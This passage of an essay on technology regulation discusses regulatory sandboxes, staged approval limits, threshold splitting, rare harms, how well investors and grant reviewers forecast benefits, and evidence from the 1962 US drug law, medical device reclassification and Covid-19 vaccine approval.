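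He argues that a sandbox helps because it keeps the ratio from becoming extreme. It works because the two errors have different consequences during a trial. Wrongly stopping the trial still forfeits the eventual release to everyone, so F stays near 1. Wrongly allowing it hurts only the trial's users, provided the regulator finds the harm before general release. Having fewer users would not change R if it reduced the benefits and the harms alike, but here it reduces mainly the harms. If the trial's users are a tenth of the population, M falls to 0.2 and R rises to 7.5. The regulator should then permit the trial even on almost worthless evidence but refuse a full release on the same evidence, so the evidence it requires should increase with exposure.

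The calculation needs values for F and M, and Kaivanto thinks nobody can supply them for general-purpose AI models, whose uses are too many and too open-ended to list. He would keep sandboxes for particular applications of those models. Kaivanto's university lists the working paper as not refereed, but this conclusion seems sound, and it would apply to any product that people can put to unlimited uses once they have it.

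### A limit that moves

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask how a regulator should set the limit on a trial when the developer knows more and worries less about the risk. They assume that development or deployment is irreversible, and they look for the rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer knows. They propose an "adaptive sandbox", in which the developer pays no tax up to a limit on scale and may not go beyond it, and the regulator raises or lowers the limit as its own evidence changes.

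Below the limit, the regulator can trust the developer's decision to stop. The developer is less cautious than the regulator, so any evidence that makes it give up would make the regulator give up too. A decision to continue is much less informative. Suppose the developer will expand if it is at least 70% sure that a product is safe, while the regulator would want to be 90% sure. Both start at 70%. The developer then runs a trial that had a 25% chance of exposing any serious danger, and nothing goes wrong. Its confidence rises to 76%, so it sincerely reports that the evidence is encouraging and that it wants to expand. The regulator would refuse on the same evidence. The trial would have needed a 74% chance of exposing the danger to raise the regulator's confidence to 90%.

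Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for a pattern in which each month without a disaster makes the developer just confident enough to continue, so a harmful product can reach full adoption. They show that this is the worst case for a regulator who relies on a simple tax. They think the pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because the absence of a disaster is the main evidence anybody gets. If the possible losses grow fast enough relative to the gains, the regulator's worst-case losses are unbounded without a hard limit.

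Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to the phases of drug trials, in which the number of patients grows only if the results are good enough. This supports a permit over a tax, as Guerreiro and his coauthors also recommended, but with a limit that changes with evidence during the trial. It doesn't establish where the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that real limits can be too strict or too lax, and their guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's information. For drugs, that information comes from controlled trials. For what they call opaque technologies, including advanced AI, they suggest that regulators may have to pay for their own research, since they might learn little just by watching.

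### Whether a late gate would ever close

Critics of staged testing say that a late refusal is unlikely. By then a company has spent money, hired people and made promises, and it may have customers. A cost-benefit test also gets easier to pass as the company spends more, even if everyone reasons correctly. Suppose a project will cost 100 and bring benefits of 80. At the start it fails by 20. Once the company has spent 70, only 30 of the cost remains, and the project passes by 50. A series of such tests could therefore allow a company to complete a project that it should not have started.

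That is a good reason for investors to look ahead at the start, but it matters less for a regulator whose main concern is harm to other people. Money already spent on a drug doesn't make it safer, and the FDA doesn't count it. The record in medicine also suggests that late gates can work. The industry group BIO reported in 2021 that, over the previous decade, about 42% of drug programmes that entered Phase 3 never moved on to an application for approval, and about 9% of those that did apply failed to win it. Companies therefore did most of the late stopping themselves, probably in part because they knew that the FDA would demand evidence of effectiveness. Officials can refuse late too. European ministers kept bovine somatotropin off the market after their own scientific committee had approved it, though on grounds the companies could not have planned for.

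Koh and Sanguanmoo add that a regulator using their rule never has a reason to relax it just because a developer has halted, so a developer can't gain by stopping work and waiting for better terms. But this assumes that the regulator cares only about the public's welfare. The rule doesn't protect against lobbying or pressure from users who would be distressed to lose the product. A regulator can reduce that pressure by publishing the conditions for the next stage before the current one begins, and by keeping trials small enough that few people come to depend on the product.

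### Staying below the threshold

If a strict test applies only above some threshold, a developer has a reason to split its work into smaller trials. Ten trials with 1,000 people each expose as many people as one trial with 10,000, yet each might qualify for lighter rules. Splitting can also distort the evidence. If a useless product has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in any one trial, it has a 22% chance of appearing to work in at least one of ten, and the developer may emphasize that one.

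The obvious response is to add up everything one developer does with the same product, and to require the developer to register every trial in advance and report all the results. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend reporting and advance analysis plans for a related reason, to give the regulator more of what the developer knows. The US exemption for research chemicals also avoids part of the problem, because it defines a "small" quantity by what the research needs, so a company gains nothing by dividing a large commercial batch into small ones.

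Exposure is harder to add up across different developers. REACH counts tonnes separately for each manufacturer or importer, so ten unrelated companies could each make 0.9 tonnes of a substance without registering it. A regulator could set a limit for the whole market, but then one company's trial would use up another's allowance. Regulators should probably tolerate some splitting of exposure among companies where the harm is modest. Where a single small trial could cause a catastrophe, the threshold should depend on the trial's danger rather than its size.

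### Harms that small trials miss

A small trial is likely to miss a rare harm. If a drug kills 1 in every 10,000 people who take it, a trial with 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including at least one death. If a million people later take the drug, it will kill about 100 of them. Passing the trial shows only that the harm isn't common.

Supporters of staged testing can answer that this is an argument for more stages. If the regulator limits the first release to 30,000 people, the chance of at least one death rises to 95%, and the expected number of deaths is three instead of 100. The regulator still has to recognise the cause. Doctors would probably notice a rare liver failure in young patients, but they could easily miss a few extra heart attacks among the elderly. To detect harms like that, the regulator needs a comparison group or good medical records, and may need far more than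 30,000 patients.

Delayed harms are more difficult, because adding people to a trial doesn't make a disease appear sooner. If a harm takes 20 years to develop, a regulator can keep the limit in place for 20 years, which would deny most people a product that may well be harmless. Or it can use early signs, such as tissue damage, to decide whether to expand, but this works only if somebody knows what to look for.

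## Can benefits be foreseen early enough to be tested?

A regulator who asks for evidence of benefit at the exploratory stage assumes that somebody can supply it. Wildavsky and Hayek doubted that anybody could, while people who want proof before exposure think a developer should at least know what its product is for. Historians of technology have collected many cases that support Wildavsky and Hayek. Economists have measured how well investors, grant reviewers and public planners forecast, with more mixed results.

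### Inventions that surprised their inventors

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, studied how aircraft designers of the 1930s came to adopt retractable landing gear. Retracting the wheels reduced drag, but the mechanism added weight and cost and could fail, so the choice was less obvious then than it looks now. John Northrop, who built some of the fastest aircraft of the time, kept the wheels fixed and put streamlined covers around them. Vincenti thought this was reasonable given what designers knew then. Designers found out which solution was better by building and flying both.

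According to the Boston Fed's *Perpetual Uncertainty*, designers took about a decade to agree that aircraft flying faster than 200 to 250 miles per hour should have retractable landing gear. Leaks were one obstacle until the rubber O-ring solved that problem in 1940. Its inventor, Niels Christensen, had perfected it while working on car brakes but could not interest manufacturers until the military build-up of the Second World War. A designer forecasting the value of retractable gear in 1932 would have had to foresee a part that came out of work on cars.

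These designers did know they wanted a faster aircraft at a bearable cost. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson analysed what a buyer should do when the goal is clear but the best way to reach it is not. He argued that the US Air Force had most reason to pay for competing designs when it wanted a large technical advance, could not tell which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply relative to the cost of the whole system.

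Suppose one of four engine designs would save $60 million in production, and an expert choosing on paper has a 40% chance of picking it. Building all four prototypes at $5 million each costs $15 million more than building one. If the prototypes reveal the best design, the expected saving rises by 0.6 × $60 million, or $36 million. If each prototype cost $15 million, the extra cost would be $45 million, which is more than the expected gain, so the buyer should trust the expert. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* suggests that the buyer should sometimes develop several systems completely before ordering one. An official who allowed only engines that were more likely than not to be the best would stop all four, because even the expert's favourite has only a 40% chance.

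People sometimes have a working invention without knowing what it is for. Nathan Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* describes how patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser, because light waves had never mattered to communications. By the early 1990s, engineers were installing fibre-optic cables that used lasers to carry nearly 1.5 million conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best transatlantic cable of 1966. The lawyers' mistake is understandable, because a telephone company could do little with a laser until someone made much better optical fibre, and they would have had to predict that second invention to see the laser's value.

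Rosenberg gives other reasons why people fail to foresee uses. The first version of an invention is often so crude that a low forecast of demand is right for that version. The ENIAC, an early electronic computer, had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a huge room, and few organisations would have wanted one. An invention can also prove useful for problems far removed from the one it was meant to solve. Doctors introduced beta-blockers for two heart conditions and now use them for more than twenty, including alcoholism.

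Experts can also be wrong about whether an invention will work. In 1940, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical because it would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower. Rosenberg reports that within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. If the committee had been able to stop work everywhere, it would have delayed the jet engine.

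These cases are strong evidence that people cannot foresee the total benefit of a major invention, even after it works. But a cost-benefit test requires only enough benefit to cover the costs, and one modest use may supply that. A regulator in the eighteenth century could have approved the steam engine as a pump for flooded mines without imagining a railway. Marconi expected ships to use radio, and the first newspaper report on the transistor suggested hearing aids. Unforeseen benefits change the decision only when the foreseen ones are too small to justify the next step, as they were when Bell's lawyers considered the laser.

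### What a list of great inventions leaves out

Rosenberg calls his evidence "anecdotal" and says he deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. His list can therefore show that many great inventions had unforeseen uses, but not how often a project with no foreseeable use becomes a great invention, which a regulator would need to know.

Suppose that 1,000 projects have a convincing forecast of benefit and 9,000 have none. Two of the first group and eight of the second become great successes. A historian who studied only the ten successes would find that 80% of them had no convincing forecast. But a project with a convincing forecast was still more than twice as likely to become a great success (0.2% against 0.09%).

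The historian's finding still matters because a test that allowed only the 1,000 well-supported projects would lose eight of the ten great successes. If each of the other 9,000 projects costs $1 million and does no harm, they are worth running when a great success brings more than about $1.1 billion in benefits. The laser would easily exceed that, but most successful products would not.

People also foresee benefits that never arrive. In a reply to Rosenberg, the economic historian Joel Mokyr points out that writers in the 1950s expected space travel to be common by the 1990s. He adds that 70% of the new products that reach supermarket shelves disappear within a year, although somebody expected each of them to sell. To measure how well people foresee benefits, researchers need forecasts recorded in advance, for failures as well as successes.

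### What investors' scores predict

Venture capitalists write down such forecasts and have a strong financial reason to get them right. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014) looked at US start-ups that first received early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and those produced about half of the total gross return.

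The three economists also obtained records from one successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion. Its partners had scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between their scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Companies that earned more than three times the investment had received much the same scores as those that lost money.

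The partners scored only companies they had already chosen, so the comparison leaves out everything they turned down. Their scores could be close to guesses within that group even if they were good at choosing companies. Similarly, height may not help much to predict which professional basketball players score most, although it helps a lot to predict who becomes a professional.

*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) fills much of this gap with the records of a small Chicago investment firm. The firm considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021, analysed 366 companies in depth and invested in 114. Jang and Kaplan checked what had happened to the companies by March 2024, including those the firm rejected. The comparison below leaves out companies that the firm rejected for being outside the American Midwest.

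| Outcome by March 2024 | Rejected at first look | Analysed, then rejected | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million in venture capital | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Failed | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The firm could clearly tell better prospects from worse ones, even when the companies were very young. A funded company was more than four times as likely to raise $10 million as one rejected at first look. Yet about two-thirds of the funded companies had not raised that much. Of the roughly 5,000 Midwestern companies the firm rejected at first look, 7%, or about 350, went on to raise $10 million. That is nearly ten times the 36 or so funded companies that did. An investor with limited money can accept that, because it needs only enough good companies to fill its fund. If a regulator with the same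 judgement had decided, those 350 companies might never have started.

The firm's score for a company's product helped predict whether the company would raise more than $10 million or $25 million. Its score for the founding team predicted whether the company would raise its first $1 million, but none of the larger sums. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to test benefits, since a regulator would also look at the product.

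Money raised is an imperfect measure of success, because it depends on what other investors believe, and some of the companies were only a few years old. The results also come from one firm that mostly looked at software, consumer, health and finance companies. More importantly, both sets of investors were predicting their own profits, which leave out most of the ways a technology helps or harms other people. A cost-benefit test has to count those effects too.

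When investors cannot foresee whether a project will succeed, they pay for information in stages, because spending a little can often improve their foresight. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, which is $10 less than it costs. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then be worth $1,000 − $110 = $890. A 10% chance of $890 is worth $89, so the experiment is worthwhile at any price below that.

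The cost of an early test varies greatly between industries. Kerr and colleagues cite industry observers who thought an internet company that once cost $5 million to set up could start for under $50,000. A new way of generating renewable energy might require building a large plant before anyone knew whether it was economical, and venture capitalists had largely stopped funding such projects.

### What grant reviewers can predict

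Grant reviewers judge work at an earlier stage than most investors do, often before there is any product in view. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) followed more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among awarded grants, a reviewer score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents. According to the abstract, the relationship persisted after allowing for each scientist's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, so the reviewers were doing more than recognising famous names.

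Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data for the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20%. They concluded that within this group the scores did a poor job of separating productive grants from unproductive ones. The review article *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports the key figure as 0.54. This means that when one more productive grant and one less productive grant are picked at random, the more productive one has the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

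The top 20% is the range that matters for funding decisions, because the NIH and other agencies usually set the cutoff somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20%. According to the same review article, the scores had some predictive power for the top 2% and almost none for the rest of the group. *Research Funding*, in which Fang's group argues for a modified lottery, cites two earlier NIH studies, one of more than 400 grants and one of 1,492, that also found that scores were weak predictors.

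The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose citations follow a bell curve and vary so much between grants that their standard deviation is as large as their average. If the better-scored of two groups of grants gets 15% more citations on average, a random grant from that group will get more citations than one from the other group only about 54% of the time. Real citations are more skewed, but the same thing can happen with any outcome that varies a lot. A small average advantage is worth having for an agency that awards thousands of grants, even though it is nearly useless for deciding between two of them.

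Neither team could see what rejected applicants would have done with the money, so the reviewers may have been better at spotting hopeless proposals than these figures suggest. But papers, citations and patents are much easier to predict and count than benefits to society. *Why do reviewers disagree*, a recent study of 134,000 reviews, quotes a literature review's description of peer review as "at best, a weak predictor" of research performance.

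There is also some evidence that reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned 150 grant proposals to 142 medical researchers for evaluation. Proposals one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower. The reviewers may have been right that novel projects fail more often, but the penalty remained when they tried to control for the proposals' quality. The effect is modest for one review, but a project that had to pass several would face it each time.

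The difficulty of finding evidence creates another bias. Reinhardt (2022), in *Efficiency, Fat Ideas, and False Negatives*, distinguishes "lean" ideas, which take little money or work to assess, from "fat" ideas, which take a lot. His lean example is the reusable rocket. Landing one was very hard, but it was easy to calculate that it would make launches cheaper. His fat examples include the study of Gila monster venom, which led to a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Under a cost-benefit test, the rocket's developer could show the benefit in a short report, while the venom researcher would have no benefit to report. The test would therefore favour ideas whose benefits are easy to show, whether or not those benefits are the largest.

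### When the project is a railway

Planners know far more about a proposed railway than a chemist knows about a new polymer. They know what the railway is for, can count the people who already travel the route, and can learn from thousands of earlier projects. If cost-benefit estimates are badly wrong even for railways, they are unlikely to be reliable for technology at the exploratory stage.

Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester, in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), compared estimates with results for 2,062 public projects, including railways, roads, dams and power plants. On average, the projects cost more and brought fewer benefits than estimated. Railways cost about 40% more than forecast and delivered about a third less benefit. With those errors, a railway forecast to bring benefits of twice its cost would end up with a benefit-cost ratio of 2 × 0.66 / 1.40, or about 0.94, so it would have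 passed the test but lost money for society. Roads did better, costing about a quarter more than planned but attracting nearly as much traffic as expected.

Forecast errors that usually run in the same direction can be partly corrected. In reference class forecasting, a planner looks up how far earlier railways missed their forecasts and adjusts the new estimate by that amount. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend this kind of correction rather than abandoning cost-benefit analysis. It corrects the average error, but any single railway may still do much better or worse than its adjusted forecast. A truly new technology has no close predecessors from which to calculate an adjustment.

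Unlike Rosenberg's inventors, who expected too little, these planners expected too much. Part of the difference arises because Rosenberg studied great successes, while Flyvbjerg and Bester included disappointments. The approval process also contributes. When officials choose the proposals with the highest estimates, they tend to pick ones whose estimates are too high by chance, so the average approved project would fall short of its estimate even if every planner were honest.

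But the planners also had something to gain from a high estimate. Officials were more likely to approve a railway that promised many passengers, whereas Marconi's low expectations for radio did not have to win anyone's approval. A developer facing a benefit test would have the same incentive as the planners. The test might then reject an honest inventor who can name only one small use and pass a rival who claims twenty. If officials cannot check the claims, a stricter threshold mainly favors developers who exaggerate more.

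### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman suggested in 1967 that optimism about a project's difficulties can be useful. He had studied eleven development projects financed by the World Bank, including a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. The mill was supposed to use bamboo from nearby forests, but soon after it opened the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere and began looking for other plants to replace it. Hirschman thought the planners might never have built the mill if they had foreseen the trouble, because they would not have foreseen their own ingenuity in dealing with it. His principle of the hiding hand holds that people underestimate both the difficulties and their ability to solve them, so the two errors roughly cancel out.

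If he was right, accurate forecasts of difficulty would do harm, because a developer who had to list every likely obstacle before starting would give up on projects that would have turned out well.

Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein tested the idea in 2016, using Flyvbjerg's much larger collection of projects. If Hirschman's principle holds, projects that cost more than planned should usually bring enough extra benefit to make up for it. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found this pattern in only about a fifth of cases. Much more often, they found what they called the malevolent hiding hand, in which planners' ignorance hid both high costs and low net benefits.

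Their result is good evidence against relying on optimism when building railways and dams, but weaker evidence about inventions. Their data measure the benefits planners intended, such as passengers or electricity, so they could miss a skill or an industry that grew up unexpectedly around a project. A half-built dam is also worth almost nothing, which gives officials a reason to keep paying when costs rise. The chemist can stop after one disappointing experiment. If she has been too optimistic, she loses $40,000, provided her funder is willing to stop too.

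### One project, many projects, a whole field

People can predict very little about the benefits of a single exploratory project. They can screen out some poor prospects and pick good ones somewhat better than chance. But their predictions correlate with outcomes at around 0.1, so requiring proof that a project's benefits will exceed its costs would mostly measure how persuasive its developer is. A reviewer can still ask for a break-even analysis of the next step.

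Predictions about groups of projects are much better than predictions about single projects. By Kerr and colleagues' figures, a venture-backed start-up has about a 6% chance of returning more than five times the investment. If an investor backs 50 start-ups with the same odds and independent results, the chance of at least one such success is 95% (1 − 0.94^50). The true chance is probably lower, because a recession or a collapse in one industry can ruin many companies at once.

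Kerr and colleagues also have some evidence that such a group does well as a whole. They matched companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with similar companies that did not. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the comparison group employed only two-thirds as many as theirs had. Investors presumably chose companies that would have grown faster anyway, as Kerr and colleagues acknowledge. Still, somebody who judged the venture-backed companies one by one would see mostly failures, even though the group's total employment grew rapidly.

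Rosenberg similarly advised governments funding research not to commit early to any single large technology. He criticised the United States for concentrating on nuclear power while neglecting other sources of energy and ways of saving it. He preferred a deliberately varied portfolio and a series of limited decisions. An authority could apply a benefit test to such a portfolio by asking a research agency to show every few years that its projects had together been worth their cost.

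This is harder to do with private developers, since many have only one product. If each company had to show benefits across its own projects, large companies would pass and start-ups could not. The authority would have to use the record of similar projects by any developer, and then decide which projects are similar. If turning the polymer into a product would cost another $1 million, the chemist's experiment needed a 3.6% chance of success to break even. Suppose 5% of antibacterial coatings reach the market but only 1% of new polymers do. Her experiment would then pass if she described it as a coating but fail if she described it as a polymer. The authority should therefore choose the categories before developers apply.

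A dangerous project should not be approved just because the average project in its fund is worthwhile. Suppose a fund has 100 projects, each costing 1 and expected to bring a benefit of 3, and one of them also carries an expected harm of 10 to bystanders. The fund's expected net benefit is 200 − 10 = 190, so it passes a cost-benefit test, but without the dangerous project the net benefit would be 198. An authority can judge the benefits of exploratory work across many projects, but it has to check each one for known harms.

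The broadest question is whether a whole field of research is worth having. Economists have had more success measuring the benefits of research as a whole than those of single experiments, because they can compare what countries spent on research with later growth in incomes and improvements in health. An essay published by BBVA OpenMind calls the benefits of basic research "essentially unmeasurable", which is a fair description of the benefits of a single experiment in basic science.

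Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, weighed those benefits against possible catastrophes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). He asked whether people would be better off if all scientific research stopped for a year. The pause would reduce future income and health, but it would also delay advances in biology that might let somebody engineer a pandemic. He took the chance of such a pandemic from a forecasting tournament that included both specialists and generalists with good forecasting records. On his preferred assumptions, the benefits of science exceeded the expected harm from disasters short of human extinction. When he included extinction, the answer depended heavily on whose forecasts he used and how much he valued future generations.

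As a simplified example of such a test, suppose a field of research costs $10 billion a year and, judging by its record, each year's work eventually brings $50 billion in benefits. If a catastrophe would do $20 trillion of damage, the field breaks even when a year's research raises the chance of one by $40 billion / $20 trillion, or 0.2 percentage points. The test can be applied without predicting which projects will succeed, but it requires an estimate of the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and the tournament's specialists and generalists differed widely on that.

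A field-level test therefore makes the benefits easier to estimate and leaves the harms as the main uncertainty. But it can't justify every project in the field. Forecasts of what AI will add to world output, for example, don't show that releasing a particular model is worthwhile. If a few lines of research account for most of the danger, restricting those would be better than stopping or approving the whole field.

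## What happened where benefits had to be shown first

Governments and companies have demanded evidence of benefits before anyone had settled how well people can forecast them. Norway's Gene Technology Act led to only one refusal on such grounds, too few to measure much. The US drug law of 1962 affected hundreds of products, and economists have argued about the results ever since. US rules on pathogen research came closer to a cost-benefit test of exploratory science. Many companies also screen their own projects at fixed checkpoints.

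### The US drug law of 1962

From 1938, a US company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 added a benefit test, which required evidence that the drug worked as the company claimed. Senator Estes Kefauver mainly wanted to stop companies from using exaggerated claims to charge high prices for slightly altered drugs. Congress passed the law after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in Europe. But the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the US market under the old safety test, although some doctors had received it for trials.

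In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether the money the law saved patients on useless drugs outweighed what they lost by going without useful ones. To estimate how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, he first built a model that predicted the number of new chemical entities (drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before) from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of compounds already introduced. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward.

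Peltzman's model predicted about 41 new compounds a year after 1962, close to the earlier average, but companies introduced about 16. He attributed the whole shortfall to the law. Other new drugs, mostly combinations of existing compounds, fell from 298 a year to 94.

That could still have been a good result if the missing drugs were useless. To find out, he checked whether doctors kept prescribing new drugs after trying them, assuming they would stop if a drug disappointed them. Compounds introduced in 1960–62 averaged 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after launch. He concluded that patients had wasted only about $0.4 million on each year's new compounds in the first year. The same compounds gave patients about $43 million of consumer surplus, the amount by which a product's value to its buyers exceeds its price.

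Peltzman then added up the surplus over each drug's life, discounting at 10% a year. One year's new compounds were worth $491 million to patients before the law and $82 million after it, a loss of about $400 million for each year the law was in force. If a drug stays useful for only 15 years, the loss is about $330 million. He compared this to a tax of 5 to 10% on prescriptions, and warned readers to treat the figures as orders of magnitude.

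He left drug safety out of this paper, so his figure does not count any injuries the stricter trials prevented and is not a full account of the law's costs and benefits.

### How much of the decline came from the law

The number of new compounds had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before Congress passed the law. Peltzman's model attributes that fall to market conditions and predicts a recovery that didn't happen. But he had only 15 years of data, and his model doesn't account for how hard it was to discover drugs. If chemists had used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s, his estimate of the law's effect would also include the resulting drop in new compounds.

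The FDA's commissioner made this argument in the 1970s, pointing out that new drugs had also become rarer in England, France and Germany. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas tested it in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* by comparing the United States with Britain. Both countries had good scientists, and thalidomide had frightened doctors in both, but Britain introduced only a safety review in 1963 and did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

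| New compounds discovered per $1 million of research | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause except US regulation, then regulation roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. More careful models by Grabowski and colleagues gave a similar result, with costs rising by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This increase was more than a third of the total rise in costs, so Peltzman was probably right that the law had a large effect but wrong to attribute the whole decline to it.

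The comparison is imperfect because British companies also sold drugs in the United States and had to meet its rules. The US law may therefore have caused some of the British decline, which would make the estimate too low. The British figures also cover only two years before 1962, so one or two unusually good years could exaggerate the fall. Later figures offer some reassurance. After Britain began to require proof of effectiveness in 1971, its productivity fell by more than half, while US productivity fell by about a quarter.

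### How many of the missing drugs were useless

Peltzman's evidence on useless drugs is weaker than his evidence on the number of new drugs. He assumed that doctors learn within four years whether a drug works. Doctors often can't tell, because many patients recover without treatment and others would have got worse anyway, so steady sales don't prove that a drug is useful. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats, and could see the heartbeats improve. A controlled trial then found that patients on these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

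Peltzman also checked his result against better-informed opinion. Hospital committees at first bought much less of the 1960–62 compounds than other buyers did, but nearly caught up within four years, which suggests that careful buyers came to value them. He then went through the American Medical Association's published evaluations, counting every doubt against the drug, and found 8 of 80 compounds from 1960–62 ineffective, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. That looks like an improvement, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain it. Peltzman emphasised that the money wasted was small in both periods and that the law seemed to have cut good and bad drugs alike. He thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect.

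A larger test came later, because the 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to help review those it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31%) ineffective. This is far above the rate Peltzman found, partly because the review included combination drugs, which his estimates mostly left out. He assumed new combinations brought patients no net benefit, but he didn't count any net loss from them. At his 10% discount rate, each year's useless combinations would have had to waste about $40 million a year indefinitely to cancel a loss of $400 million. That was under 1% of prescription sales in 1970, but a lot for one year's new combinations.

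The law therefore probably kept out many useless products as well as some valuable ones. Nobody has a good list of the valuable ones, since companies never developed most of them. Peltzman's estimate of a net loss depends heavily on how many there were.

### Medical devices under lighter approval

Researchers get a better comparison when a government relaxes a requirement for only some products than they get from a single national law. The FDA has done this with medical devices, which it divides into three classes by risk. A company generally has to provide clinical evidence for a Class III device. For a Class II device, it usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most Class I devices need no approval. In a survey of mostly young companies, approval cost an average of $75 million for Class III and $24 million for Class II.

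In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared types of device that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it did not move.

| Change after the move | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents per year | Up 140% to 337% | Up 62%, but uncertain |
| New firms entering | Up 600%, from 0.1 a year | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the device | Little change | Down 32% |
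| Hospitalisations linked to the device | Possibly up | Down 61% to 71% |

After devices were moved from Class III to Class II, the least experienced companies increased their device submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. This supports the view that the fixed costs of approval burden newcomers most. Patents are only a rough measure of benefit to patients, but the patents in this case were also cited more often and were worth more to investors.

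The fall in hospitalisations after moves to Class I is surprising, because the FDA had stopped checking the devices before sale. Rogers thinks lawsuits explain it. Companies could use FDA clearance as a defence in court, but lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I. Large companies, which have more to lose in court, improved safety most. When the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that no longer had this legal protection, safety did not detectably change. The evidence therefore supports replacing premarket review with liability for some devices, but is little help in judging whether to remove review where nobody can sue effectively.

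The effect on safety of moving devices from Class III to Class II is less certain. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), a summary of earlier results, reported more hospitalisations but no change in deaths or life-threatening events. Fiedler's *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* described the findings on harm as mixed and noisy, and in the study's 2025 version the rise in hospitalisations is not statistically significant. Only 12 types of device made this move on the FDA's own initiative, so the study could easily miss a real increase in harm.

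All the devices were also established products that the FDA had picked because they seemed relatively safe. Rogers finds that the share of reported problems that were serious tended to rise when a device was moved to a lower class early in its life, and to fall when it was moved late. The estimated effect switches from a rise to a fall about 30 years after a device's introduction for moves to Class II, and 63 years after for moves to Class I. The exact ages are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that evidence before sale is most useful while a product is new and people are still discovering how it fails. The study supports dropping requirements for old products, but it isn't evidence for or against imposing them on research that has not yet produced a product.

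### Proof, delay and cost

These results don't show the effect of a benefit test alone, because each government changed several things at once. The 1962 law also removed the deadline for the FDA's decision and gave the agency control over trials on people. Average approval times for new compounds rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to the rough data that Grabowski and colleagues used. For a drug with 12 years of patent protection left, another 20 months of waiting removes about 14% of its protected sales, whether officials are checking that the drug works or the application is sitting in a queue.

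| Change | Requirement to show benefit | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 drug law | Added | Control of trials, no deadline for a decision |
| Devices moved from Class III to II | Weakened | Lower cost, shorter delay |
| Devices moved from Class II to I | Removed | No review, less legal protection |
| 1992 law on drug company fees | Kept | Faster review |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Kept | Faster review, public money |

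Reducing the delay in drug approval helped patients considerably, even though companies still had to prove that their drugs worked. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to review applications faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their highest estimate of the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe was 56,000 years.

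The Covid-19 vaccines are a more dramatic example. The FDA asked for a vaccine that prevented at least half of cases, and Pfizer and BioNTech tested theirs on more than 40,000 people. They counted 8 cases in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group. The FDA authorised the vaccine in December 2020, less than a year after scientists identified the virus. The working paper *Peltzman Revisited* calls the net benefits of accelerated approval unprecedented.

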